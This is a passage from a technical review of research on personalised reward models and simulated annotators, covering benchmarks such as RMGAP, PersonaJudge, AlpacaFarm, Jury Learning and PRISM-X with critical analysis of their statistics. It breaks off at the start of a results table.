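Some benchmarks state a person's taste outright, so reward models don't have to learn it from comparisons. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 prompts, then write a more specific prompt to suit each answer. For example, one answer about armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and another suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly between two answers 70.0% of the time and picked the right one out of four 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reward models therefore often fail to apply a preference even when the prompt states it, and better estimates of a user's weights would not fix this.

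*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 real questions, each with a list of points the person asking wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to each question that covered those points and one that avoided them. Most reward models that saw only the question and the two answers chose correctly between 60% and 72% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, did best, with 72% to 76% depending on the subject.

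These models had no information about the person, so their accuracy measures how closely one person's preferences match what people generally want. The preferred answers were also somewhat better overall. Human checkers rated them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6, which would help a predictor that ignores personal taste.

Giving the reward models the person's earlier questions made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues did better by training a separate model to turn those questions into a list of what the person probably wants, which restored the lost accuracy and often improved it slightly. Reward models fine-tuned for personalisation, including VPL and PAL, scored between 49% and 68%, mostly below the general models. But the benchmark has only one question per person, so the personalised models had no earlier comparisons to learn from, and the team had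 to adapt them.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked people whether personalised answers were better than generic ones. A language model extracted facts and preferences about each user from real chatbot conversations, and three annotators decided which were relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then wrote answers using the relevant ones, and the same annotators compared each answer with a generic one. They rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic version.

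Reward models trained on these ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with them. The annotators' ratings correlated about as weakly with one another (0.325), so the low figure partly reflects disagreement among the annotators. Averaging three such raters gives a reliability of about 0.59, so a perfect predictor of the underlying average opinion would correlate at about 0.77 with their average rating. The reward models therefore had considerable room to improve, but they modelled the pooled opinions of three outsiders, and the users for whom the answers were written never rated those answers.

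## PersonaJudge: imitating annotators from their past judgements and reasons

Personalised reward models turn a person's comparisons into a few learned weights. Another approach is to put some of the person's past judgements directly into a language model's prompt, add a new pair of outputs and ask how that person would judge them. This needs no training, and the examples can include information that a Bradley–Terry loss does not use, such as the person's explanations of their choices.

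*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 32 professional annotators. Three annotators judged each of 1,400 conversations, 700 from each half of Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each half had 21 annotators, and ten annotators worked on both. Each annotator made 100 judgements for each half they worked on, for a total of 4,200. They could choose reply A, reply B or "neutral", which the interface presented as equally valid. They chose neutral in 31% of the helpfulness judgements and 44% of the harmlessness judgements.

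Each annotator first judged a pair of replies while the interface logged clicks, scrolling, pauses and mouse movements. This took just under a minute. The annotator then watched a replay of the session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, compared the replies and reached a decision. The replay and explanation took about five more minutes.

For each annotator and task, the team kept 40 judgements as a pool of examples and tested predictions on the other 60. The test therefore used new pairs, but the annotators were the same and the judgements did not come from a later period. No annotator judged the same pairs again after a delay, so the study cannot show how many prediction errors come from annotators' inconsistency.

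### Two questions for every pair

The prompt tells the language model to follow the patterns in the examples instead of applying its own standards. It first asks whether the annotator would have a preference at all. For this question, the team relabelled the examples as "no preference" or "has a preference" and drew equal numbers of each. If the model answers "no preference", the prediction is neutral. Otherwise a second prompt asks which reply the annotator would prefer, with examples split evenly between choices of A and choices of B. (An even split is impossible with only one example.)

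Every example contains the annotator's judgement, either alone or with the interface log, the spoken reasons or both. The team tried all four combinations with one, two, four and eight examples and with four language models from 2024 and 2025, for a total of 64 settings. For comparison, an unpersonalised judge answered the same two questions without examples. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

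| Evidence in each example | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (unpersonalised judge) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Examples raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness across all 64 settings. Accuracy on harmlessness rose from 44.4% with one example to 50.0% with four and 50.3% with eight. On helpfulness, it was 51.9% with either four or eight.

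He and colleagues recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples that include reasons. This setting reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model without examples. Those gains are probably somewhat inflated because the team chose this setting from 64 candidates using the same test judgements. After a correction for testing so many settings, only three beat the unpersonalised judge on harmlessness and none did on helpfulness.

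### What the examples changed

Without examples, the language models answered neutral on only 1–2% of harmlessness pairs and at most 4% of helpfulness pairs. With examples, the rate rose to between 10% and 20%, depending on the model and the task.

This shift accounts for the whole average gain. The published answer rates and accuracies imply that, on harmlessness, the unpersonalised judge matched about 79% of the answers in which an annotator preferred one reply, and almost none of the neutral ones. With examples, the models matched about 58% and 36% respectively. On helpfulness, adding examples reduced accuracy on answers with a preference from about 70% to 63%, while the models matched 24% of the neutral answers. A developer who only wanted to predict which reply a person would pick when they had a preference would, on average, have done better without the examples.

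### Reasons and interface logs as evidence of taste

Adding spoken reasons to the judgements raised accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, though only the helpfulness gain was statistically significant. The reasons can be useful even if they don't accurately describe how the annotator decided. Wu's swap experiment showed that people can explain choices they never made, but even an after-the-fact justification may reveal which qualities a person tends to care about.

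In the time it takes to explain one judgement, an annotator could make about five more. With this prompt, the extra judgements would have added little, since accuracy levelled off after four examples. That may be a limit of prompting more than of the evidence from past judgements. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) imitated four annotators who had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each judgement. A 4-billion-parameter model matched the annotator's label 47.2% of the time with no history and 54.5% with 50 past examples and a written profile. Fine-tuning the same model on hundreds of the annotator's judgements and reasons raised this to 63.8%. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller for much larger models.

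Chen and colleagues also tested how well annotators can be identified from their explanations. After the team removed much of the influence of the annotated sentences, a classifier picked the right annotator out of four 56.5% of the time from one label and explanation, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 explanations. A handful of examples may therefore reflect the texts under discussion more than the annotator. The classifier also relied partly on writing style, such as length and hedging, which does not necessarily help to predict a choice.

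Adding interface logs lowered accuracy whether or not the examples included reasons. The team gave the model these logs as long lists of events with screen coordinates and timestamps, and suggests that summaries such as reading time or the number of re-reads might work better.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, collected summaries of that kind on 1,000 pairs from the same helpfulness data. They blurred the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over it to read. Annotators went back to the reply they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. Going back and forth between the two replies was more common among people who disagreed with each other, and those people also read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315).

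A developer could use signals like these to identify hesitant past judgements and give them less weight. The signals are less promising as evidence of an annotator's taste, because knowing that the annotator re-read the winning reply adds little to the label, and there is no log for a pair the annotator hasn't seen.

### Another annotator's examples

Examples might help just by showing the model what the task looks like. To test this, He and colleagues compared the model's prediction for each annotator with its predictions for other annotators of the same pair, which used those annotators' examples. An annotator's own examples gave 47.7% accuracy on harmlessness and 51.5% on helpfulness, compared with 45.0% and 47.1% for other annotators' examples. Both differences were statistically significant, and they are the study's best evidence that the method picks up something specific to each annotator.

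On harmlessness, the advantage rose from nothing with one example to about four points with more, as one would expect if the model were learning about a person. On helpfulness, it was already four points with one example and stayed there, so the team's statement that the advantage was negligible with one example and grew with more is true only of harmlessness. A small part of the helpfulness advantage may come from two annotators who had rarely answered neutral. The team skipped the first question for them, which gave the model information about them that it had not learned from the examples.

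Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a similar test on business ideas, described in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*. Experts scored about 300 AI-generated product ideas on six qualities. Language models then predicted an expert's scores after seeing up to nine past scores from either that expert or others. For most qualities, the predictions were closer when the models saw the expert's own scores.

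Some of that advantage must come from learning how strict an expert is, which doesn't help with comparisons. The team also measured what share of the ideas in an expert's top half the model also placed in its top half, which strictness doesn't affect. Using the expert's own scores raised this overlap from 46% to 62% for technical validity and from 49% to 67% for market size, but lowered it from 68% to 56% for innovativeness.

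### Each person's favourite answer

A much simpler way to imitate someone is to always predict the answer they give most often. This uses the person's history but ignores the replies. The table compares it with other predictors on the pairs where at least two of the three annotators agreed.

| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer of the pair's three annotators | 79.8% | 76.7% |
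| PersonaJudge, average of 64 settings | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| The person's own most frequent answer | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| The most frequent answer across all annotators | 45.1% | 34.3% |

On the full test set, PersonaJudge scored 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness than a baseline that always predicts the person's favourite answer. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.95 and p = 0.14). On a conference poster, He and colleagues accept that the method doesn't beat this baseline and present it as a complement to judges that predict the consensus.

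Annotator 17 shows how this can happen. On harmlessness, the unpersonalised judge, which nearly always takes a side, matched this annotator on between 5% and 18% of pairs, depending on the model. The annotator almost certainly answered neutral most of the time, so always predicting neutral would have been right on most pairs. PersonaJudge's accuracy for this annotator averaged 53%, but it varied from 30% with one example to 78% with four and 61% with eight, perhaps because the team drew each set of examples only once.

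The design of the prompt probably makes the problem worse. Half of the examples for the first question are neutral and half are not, so someone who answers neutral 80% of the time looks the same as someone who does so 20% of the time. The favourite-answer rule relies on the information that this balancing removes. A developer could state the person's usual rate in the prompt, but the team did not test that.

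The comparison also uses PersonaJudge's average over all settings, including those with interface logs. The recommended setting is about eight or nine points above the favourite-answer rule on both tasks. The team reports no significance test for this gap, and the way it chose the setting makes the gap look larger than it would on new judgements.

The majority answer in the table looks far out of reach, but it has an unfair advantage because it includes the vote of the person it is predicting. Whenever three people produce a majority, at least two of them match it. Three people answering at random would match their majority 71% of the time. It is more informative to ask how well one annotator's answer predicts another's. The published figures imply that two annotators agreed on about 60% of these harmlessness pairs and 53% of the helpfulness pairs. On helpfulness, then, the average imitation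 was about as accurate as a colleague's answer. (Leaving out the pairs on which all three people disagreed makes the annotators look more alike than they were.)

### When an annotator departs from the consensus

Annotators disagreed with the majority in 20% of the harmlessness judgements and 23% of the helpfulness judgements. A predictor that always gives the majority answer gets all of these wrong. PersonaJudge predicted 36.7% and 36.0% of them correctly, respectively, which He and colleagues say group-level information could not achieve.

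Random guessing would get 33%, however, because it doesn't follow the majority either. PersonaJudge often departed from the majority. The reported figures imply that on harmlessness it did so in 59% of the cases where the annotator did too, and in 48% of the cases where the annotator agreed with the majority.

The team treats the 12-point difference as evidence that the model could predict when this particular person would dissent. But an annotator can only dissent on a pair that split the group, and such pairs tend to be hard for any judge. The same objection applies to the finding that the model and the annotator gave the same answer 62–63% of the time when both departed from the majority, instead of the 50% expected by chance. If most people preferred A, a dissenter may be more likely to answer neutral than B, and a model could do the same without any information about the dissenter. Repeating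 the comparison with other annotators' examples on just these pairs would settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

### Who is hard to imitate

Average accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 38% to 57% on harmlessness and from 39% to 66% on helpfulness. Annotators who often answered neutral were harder to predict, especially on helpfulness, where the correlation between neutral answers and accuracy was −0.89. This follows almost directly from the models rarely predicting neutral on that task, which made every neutral answer likely to count as an error. On harmlessness, where the models predicted neutral more successfully, the correlation was only −0.27.

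Annotators who disagreed more with their colleagues were harder to predict (−0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness). If the method had learned each person's taste well, its accuracy would depend less on how ordinary that taste was. This suggests that the predictions still relied mostly on the language model's general standard for a good reply.

Ten people did both tasks. Their share of neutral answers on one task correlated at 0.73 with their share on the other, while PersonaJudge's accuracy for each person hardly correlated between tasks (0.18). Ten people is a small sample, but Prolific found something similar in HUMAINE, where a rater's past votes helped predict whether they would call a tie but not which model they would prefer.

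### Personas in place of past judgements

Imitating annotators from a short description of who they are would be much cheaper. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), Sarumi, Welch and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B descriptions based on the demographics of real annotators. They had it relabel 1,120 tweets about Brexit, which six people had labelled for hate speech, and the roughly 4,000 chatbot conversations in ConvAbuse, which eight people had labelled for abuse.

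The personas agreed with one another much more than the human annotators did. With no randomness in the model's answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for the Brexit personas and 0.35 for the annotators. On ConvAbuse it was 0.91 for the personas and 0.65 for the annotators. Adding randomness lowered the personas' agreement, but random variation poorly represents differences in outlook.

Sarumi and colleagues then looked for the persona whose labels most resembled each real annotator's. On ConvAbuse, seven of the eight annotators matched "Olivia, a female and white british person" best, and the eighth matched Sophia, a white woman from the United Kingdom. The other six personas matched nobody, including Emma, whose description was identical to Olivia's except for the name. The demographic details therefore cannot explain why Olivia matched more annotators than Emma. When the personas' labels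 are nearly the same, small differences determine which one is closest.

On the Brexit tweets, a persona described as a male Muslim migrant best matched two annotators from the group with a Western background. This result is harder to interpret because the prompt's question was about hate "towards Brexit" rather than whether a tweet about Brexit or immigration contains hate speech.

Models newer than Llama 2 have the same difficulty. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, gave demographic profiles to 23 open-weight models and compared their ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with those of the matching groups. In the 12 models trained to follow instructions, the profiles had almost no effect on average. They made predictions slightly better for some groups, including white annotators and men, and worse for others, most of all Black annotators.

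The models tended to exaggerate differences between groups or invent them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the matching profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile for women raised the models' ratings by 0.039. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) likewise found that persona prompts were the most erratic of the prompting methods it compared, and often the worst.

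Demographic descriptions add little even when a model is trained to use them. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei et al., 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five collections of ratings, giving it each annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both. Demographics improved predictions for annotators in the training data, but the ID number improved them far more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference. Most of the improvement from demographics was for annotators with a unique combination of attributes, which the model could use like an ID number. For annotators outside the training data, neither demographics nor ID numbers meaningfully improved predictions over the text alone.

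## AlpacaFarm: a panel of simulated annotators in place of a crowd

PersonaJudge tried to predict how particular people would judge. A simulated panel's combined judgements only need to resemble a crowd's, so its individual members don't have to resemble anyone. That may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know which of several training methods produces the outputs people would like best.

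In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built a panel of simulated annotators to stand in for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers charged about $300 for 1,000 comparisons, while the panel cost between $6 and $12. The team meant the panel to replace people only while researchers compared methods. Researchers would then use the best method to train again on real human judgements.

### Thirteen annotators and a coin

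The 13 simulated annotators were different prompts for three OpenAI models: five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for the older Davinci003. The prompts varied in their examples, format and the number of comparisons the model judged at once. One GPT-4 prompt asked the model to prefer long outputs, and another asked it to prefer short ones. The team also set the models to answer with some randomness, and shuffled the order of the outputs because the models tended to pick whichever came first.

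People also contradict themselves, so before using the panel's labels for training, the team replaced half of them with coin tosses. This has the same effect as reversing 25% of the labels, and it halves the cost. As with the labels Wu flipped, the more popular output keeps a smaller lead. Here the lead halves, so an 80% preference becomes 65%. The team left the labels unchanged when it used the panel to evaluate finished models.

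### Agreement with crowdworkers

For comparison, the team recruited 34 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a set of test questions. It later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. This removal slightly favours the simulation because GPT-4 was part of the panel.

Without the reversed labels, the panel matched the majority of three workers 65% of the time, and a fourth worker matched it 66% of the time. One of the GPT-4 prompts reached 68%. A simulated judgement therefore predicted the majority about as well as one worker's judgement did, but a perfect predictor might do much better. Given the fourth worker's 66%, it could match the majority anywhere from 66% to 83% of the time, depending on how evenly disagreement is spread across the pairs.

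Combining several simulated votes did not increase the panel's agreement with the crowd. The majority of four panel votes differed from the majority of four workers on 38% of pairs. Dubois and colleagues call this a low bias, but they define human bias as zero. A second group of four workers would be a fairer comparison, since its majority would also differ from the first group's on some pairs.

The panel and the workers had similar style preferences. Workers chose the longer output 62% of the time and the panel 64%. Workers chose outputs with lists 69% of the time and the panel 63%.

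The team also measured how variable each source of judgements was, by checking how often one judgement differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of judgements | Differs from the majority of three others |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| Panel of 13 | 26% |
| Crowdworkers | 35% |
| Panel of 13 with 25% of labels reversed | 43% |

### Ranking the training methods

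To test the whole procedure, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 example answers and had it write pairs of outputs for another 10,000 instructions. The crowdworkers and the panel judged these pairs. The team then used several methods to train models on each set of judgements. People evaluated the models trained on human judgements, and the panel evaluated those trained on its own judgements. The table shows how often each model's answers beat Davinci003's on 805 new instructions.

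| Model | Panel | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-N answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred output of each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Starting model, no preference data | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Model fine-tuned on 52,000 example answers, no preference data | 39.2% | 40.7% |

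Across these six models and four that the team had not trained, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The four outside models inflate this figure because they include GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA, which almost any judge would rank at the top and bottom. Without the four, the correlation is 0.94. They also test only the panel's evaluations, not its value for training.

Only four of the remaining six models learned from preferences. The panel ranked those four in the same order as people did, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The team dropped two other methods after they did badly in simulation, so it could not have found a method that the panel rejects but people like.

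The panel predicted the models' ranking more accurately than it predicted their win rates. It gave ChatGPT a win rate of 61.4%, compared with 52.9% from people, and underrated the PPO model by about eight points. People ranked the PPO model above ChatGPT, probably because the team had asked ChatGPT for short answers. The best training settings also differed. The penalty that keeps PPO close to the starting model worked best at 0.02 with human judgements and at 0.002 with simulated ones.

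### Why a consistent judge hid overoptimisation

With training on human judgements, win rates rose at first and then fell as PPO ran for longer or best-of-N selection chose from more answers. The noisy panel reproduced this overoptimisation. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the training labels and evaluated the results, win rates kept rising. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers then looked much better than PPO, although PPO did better under human judgements.

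The noisy panel differs from the single prompt in having varied annotators and randomly reversed labels. In an appendix, Dubois and colleagues separate the effects of these two differences using best-of-N selection. Thirteen annotators without reversed labels produced no decline. A single GPT-4 prompt with reversed labels seemed to produce one, and combining the two produced the strongest decline. The random reversals therefore account for most of the effect.

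A likely reason is that a reward model can learn a consistent judge's rule fairly accurately from 10,000 labels. The same judge then evaluates the policy, so any quirk the reward model has learned from the judge counts as an improvement. When a quarter of the labels are reversed, each carries at most 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, so 10,000 of them contain about as much information as 1,900 reliable ones. The resulting reward model makes more errors, and strong optimisation finds the outputs that it scores too highly. Gao and colleagues similarly found that optimising against proxy reward models trained on less data gave worse results when scored by their gold reward model.

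This is weaker evidence about people than it appears. The team tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimisation. The panel was therefore designed to reproduce the human result and did not predict it. At 25%, the panel was also more variable than the workers. A rough calculation from the table suggests that reversing between 11% and 15% of the labels would have matched the workers' variability. Even 17.5% produced no overoptimisation, so human overoptimisation probably had causes besides inconsistent labels.

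Randomly reversing labels also imitates human inconsistency only crudely, because it affects obvious choices as often as close ones. Later work has sometimes treated the reversal rate as a measurement of human disagreement. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites AlpacaFarm and another paper for a realistic human disagreement rate of about 25%, but in AlpacaFarm 25% is the share of labels the team reversed.

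The noise made the panel less useful for training a model directly. People preferred a PPO model trained on the noisy panel over Davinci003 43% of the time, about the same as for the starting model (44%). Training on judgements from the single GPT-4 prompt raised this to 50%, and training on human judgements raised it to 55%. A consistent judge is therefore the better choice for developers who plan to release a model trained on simulated judgements, while the noisy panel suits those studying the effects of noisy human labels.

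### Jury learning

None of AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators corresponds to a real person, so a developer can't ask who disagreed with a verdict or give some group more votes. An earlier system, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), allowed this by modelling thousands of real annotators individually and letting the user decide who sits on the panel.

The data consists of toxicity ratings instead of preference pairs. It covers 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model combines a language model, which processes the comment, with the kind of recommender system used to predict which films someone will like. It learns a list of numbers for each annotator and each demographic group, and uses them with the text to predict that annotator's rating.

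The user then fills 12 seats, for example with six women and six men, or with more Black jurors for comments about race. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many randomly drawn juries and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

On new comments, predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everybody. A version given only each annotator's demographic groups was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from people's own past ratings, which agrees with Orlikowski and colleagues' later finding that annotator IDs improve predictions much more than demographics do. The improvement was largest for annotators whose ratings the standard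 model predicted poorly. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues also tested the verdicts against real groups. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, the average of the ten predictions was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. The comments were new to the system, but it already had other ratings from the same annotators, which it needs for everyone it models.

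The team then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the share they had in the original data, and their juries changed 14% of the classifications. No real juries with those compositions rated the comments, so the 14% measures only how much the choice of jurors changes the model's output. But the model predicted the real ratings of individual jurors much more accurately than the standard model did, with an average error of 0.62 against 1.05.

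*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to preference pairs. It fits personalised reward models with a method such as LoRe and treats them as potential jurors. The jury can represent different views only if the personal weights capture real differences in taste, but Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from such weights in the real preference data they tested.

### Synthetic labellers in motor control

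Researchers who train agents to play games or control simulated bodies had replaced annotators with programs long before AlpacaFarm. A formula usually defines success in these tasks, so a synthetic labeller can choose whichever of two clips of behaviour scores higher. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compared such labels with human ones on Atari games. On most games, human labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic labels. *B-Pref* (2021) added synthetic teachers that make mistakes, and found that learning methods often did poorly with them.

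In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made the comparison in more detail, using a simulated two-legged figure learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the team used the majority choice. For the first round of feedback, people and the synthetic labeller judged the same clips. The team then trained policies on each set of labels and scored them against a policy trained directly on the formula, with a score of 1 meaning that the two did equally well.

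| Task | Human and synthetic labels match | Policy score, human labels | Policy score, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Human and synthetic labels matched least often for running, yet the two running policies were the most alike. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that policies can perform similarly without close agreement on labels. Ties may partly explain this. People often called the clips equal, while the synthetic labeller never did, so every human tie counted as a mismatch even though the two clips may have been nearly equal in quality. The researchers suggest that ties also explain why human labels did better in the first round. With only three tasks, though, the inverse relationship between matching labels and similar policies could easily be a coincidence.

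The policies trained on human and synthetic labels performed almost identically until the last of ten rounds of feedback, then diverged. For standing, the average score over the rest of training was 0.61 with human labels and 0.96 with synthetic ones. The gap was smaller for walking (0.80 against 0.91) and running (0.53 against 0.60). The researchers think people found it harder to guide the figure once its behaviour was close to the goal. The test also favours the synthetic labeller, because the formula that generated its labels also scored the policies. The figure that people trained to walk was actually running, with both feet off the ground at times, and the formula may have penalised behaviour that people were happy with.

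Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not help. For walking, a policy trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement scored 0.56, compared with 0.87 for one trained on 100 pairs chosen at random. Discarding contested comparisons may therefore lose useful information, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries.

### Personas and learned aggregation

Newer panels often give each judge a separate task and use a trained model to combine the results. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten LLM judges, each scoring answers on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. A separate language model played 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each of 2,000 answers, a randomly chosen persona gave an overall rating, and the team trained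 an *aggregator* to predict that rating from the ten scores.

One version of the aggregator learns a curve for each judge and adds up the results:

predicted rating = s₁(truthfulness) + s₂(clarity) + … + s₁₀(creativity)

A curve can subtract a lot for a false answer while adding little for the step from good to excellent, which a plain average can't do. The curves explained 57.5% of the variance in the personas' ratings, and a small neural network explained 57.8%. A plain average of the judges, converted to the rating scale, explained 49.8%. A linear fit explained 54.4%, so more than half of the curves' gain over the plain average came from better scaling. When the target was the average rating of all 14 personas, the curves explained 69.5%.

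Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that no person rated any of these answers for the study. The curves can therefore show only which scores go with one language model's ratings when it plays 14 roles, although they say the curves reveal which qualities people value most. Sarumi and colleagues found that personas agreed with one another far more than the annotators they represented did, and the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) likewise warns that language models' judgements compress human disagreement. An aggregator trained on persona ratings would learn any such distortion as part of human preference.

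Studies that check personas against people give little reason for confidence in them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) simulated discussions between two experts who had labelled the same material and then settled their differences. Even when the simulated experts started with the real experts' labels, they reached the real experts' final answer only 47.6% of the time with personas and 52.1% without. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) tested persona-based judges of programming answers against six graduate students. The judges and students agreed 89.5% of the time on ordinary prompts but 50% on prompts rewritten for a persona. The second figure comes from only eight comparisons, and the researchers had selected comparisons on which at least two judges agreed, so both figures provide little evidence about harder cases.

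### How many votes a panel really has

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all fail together. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt added much less than a new family.

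Both studies used items with a correct answer, and a panel judging matters of taste may behave differently. But Dubois and colleagues found a similar pattern: most of the variation in their panel came from the choice among GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003. Writing more prompts for those three models would probably have added simulated annotators without making the panel much more varied.

Human labels can improve on simple voting among LLM judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested judges on comparisons of chatbot answers that contain advertising. A single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences predicted held-out human labels more accurately than the majority vote of eight LLM judges without that training. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) keeps the panel but learns to predict how reliable each judge will be on a given item, then picks the jury accordingly. These juries matched human experts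 better than single judges or fixed juries did, although the reliability predictions only partly carried over to new subjects.

### Simulated crowds without a panel

Researchers who only need a stand-in for human feedback often use a single reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses one based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements. The model scores both outputs, the difference in scores is converted into a Bradley–Terry probability, and the simulated choice is sampled from it. Unlike AlpacaFarm's reversals, this noise mostly affects pairs with similar scores. But because every simulated choice comes from the same scores, this method represents all disagreement as one annotator's inconsistency.

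AlpacaFarm's data and its reversed labels have stayed in use longer than its panel of simulated annotators. *PORT* (2026) tests a new training method on AlpacaFarm with a gold reward model in place of people, and reverses 30% of the labels to imitate noisy annotators. It reports scores from the gold model and win rates judged by GPT, and cites the cost of human evaluation as the reason for this approach.

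In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used simulated annotators to plan an experiment with people. They were testing an interface that breaks two long answers into short claims so that annotators can compare them more easily. In simulations with adjustable noise, the interface helped most when annotators were uncertain. In the experiment, which had 160 participants, choices made with the interface matched the existing labels in Bai and colleagues' data 4.7 percentage points more often overall and 6.4 points more often when participants were unsure, though each comparison took about 18 seconds longer.

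## PRISM-X: 530 people and their simulated counterparts

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated judgements with those of a whole group, as AlpacaFarm did, and with those of individuals, as PersonaJudge did. They brought back 530 people who had rated language models two years earlier and asked them to compare models trained on those ratings. They then had GPT-4o simulate each participant in the same experiment.

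### The ratings from 2023

The old ratings come from PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues collected in November and December 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first answered a survey about themselves, their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. The team then asked them to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the one the participant rated highest continued the conversation. The team told all 21 models to limit answers to 50 words, partly to stop length from affecting the ratings. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings, about 46 per person.

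People disagreed about which model was best. In the US sample, even the most widely liked model had only a 45% chance of getting a participant's top rating when it was among the models answering, compared with about 25% for a random choice among four. This is the usual argument for personalisation, since no single model would be most people's favourite. Lasting differences in taste could explain the split, but it could also arise because models are good at different topics.

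### Four models, judged blind

For the follow-up in September 2025, the team prepared four models.

| Model | What it used from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Base | Nothing (Llama 3.1 8B as released by Meta) |
| Pooled fine-tuning | Everyone's ratings |
| Personalised fine-tuning | Everyone's ratings, plus learned weights for each person |
| Prompting | A description of the person, placed in the prompt |

The team trained the pooled model with ordinary DPO. The personalised model also learned ten weights for each participant. These weights mix ten shared blocks of vectors into a single block, which goes in front of the conversation as if it were ten extra words. This resembles the weighted sums in personalised reward models, except that the weights change what the model writes instead of how it scores an output. Half of the training loss used the same generic block for everyone, so that the model would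 also work for people outside the training data.

Each participant saw one of four versions of the prompted model. Two versions used Llama 8B and two used Llama 70B. For each model size, one prompt contained only the participant's demographics, and the other added the participant's own statement of what they wanted from AI and GPT-4o's summary of their past choices.

Each participant completed four trials, one for each of the three original kinds of conversation and one about emotional wellbeing, which was not in the training data. In each trial, they wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models and chose their favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The interface showed the models in random order and hid their identities.

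| Model | First choice after one reply | Rating compared with base | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
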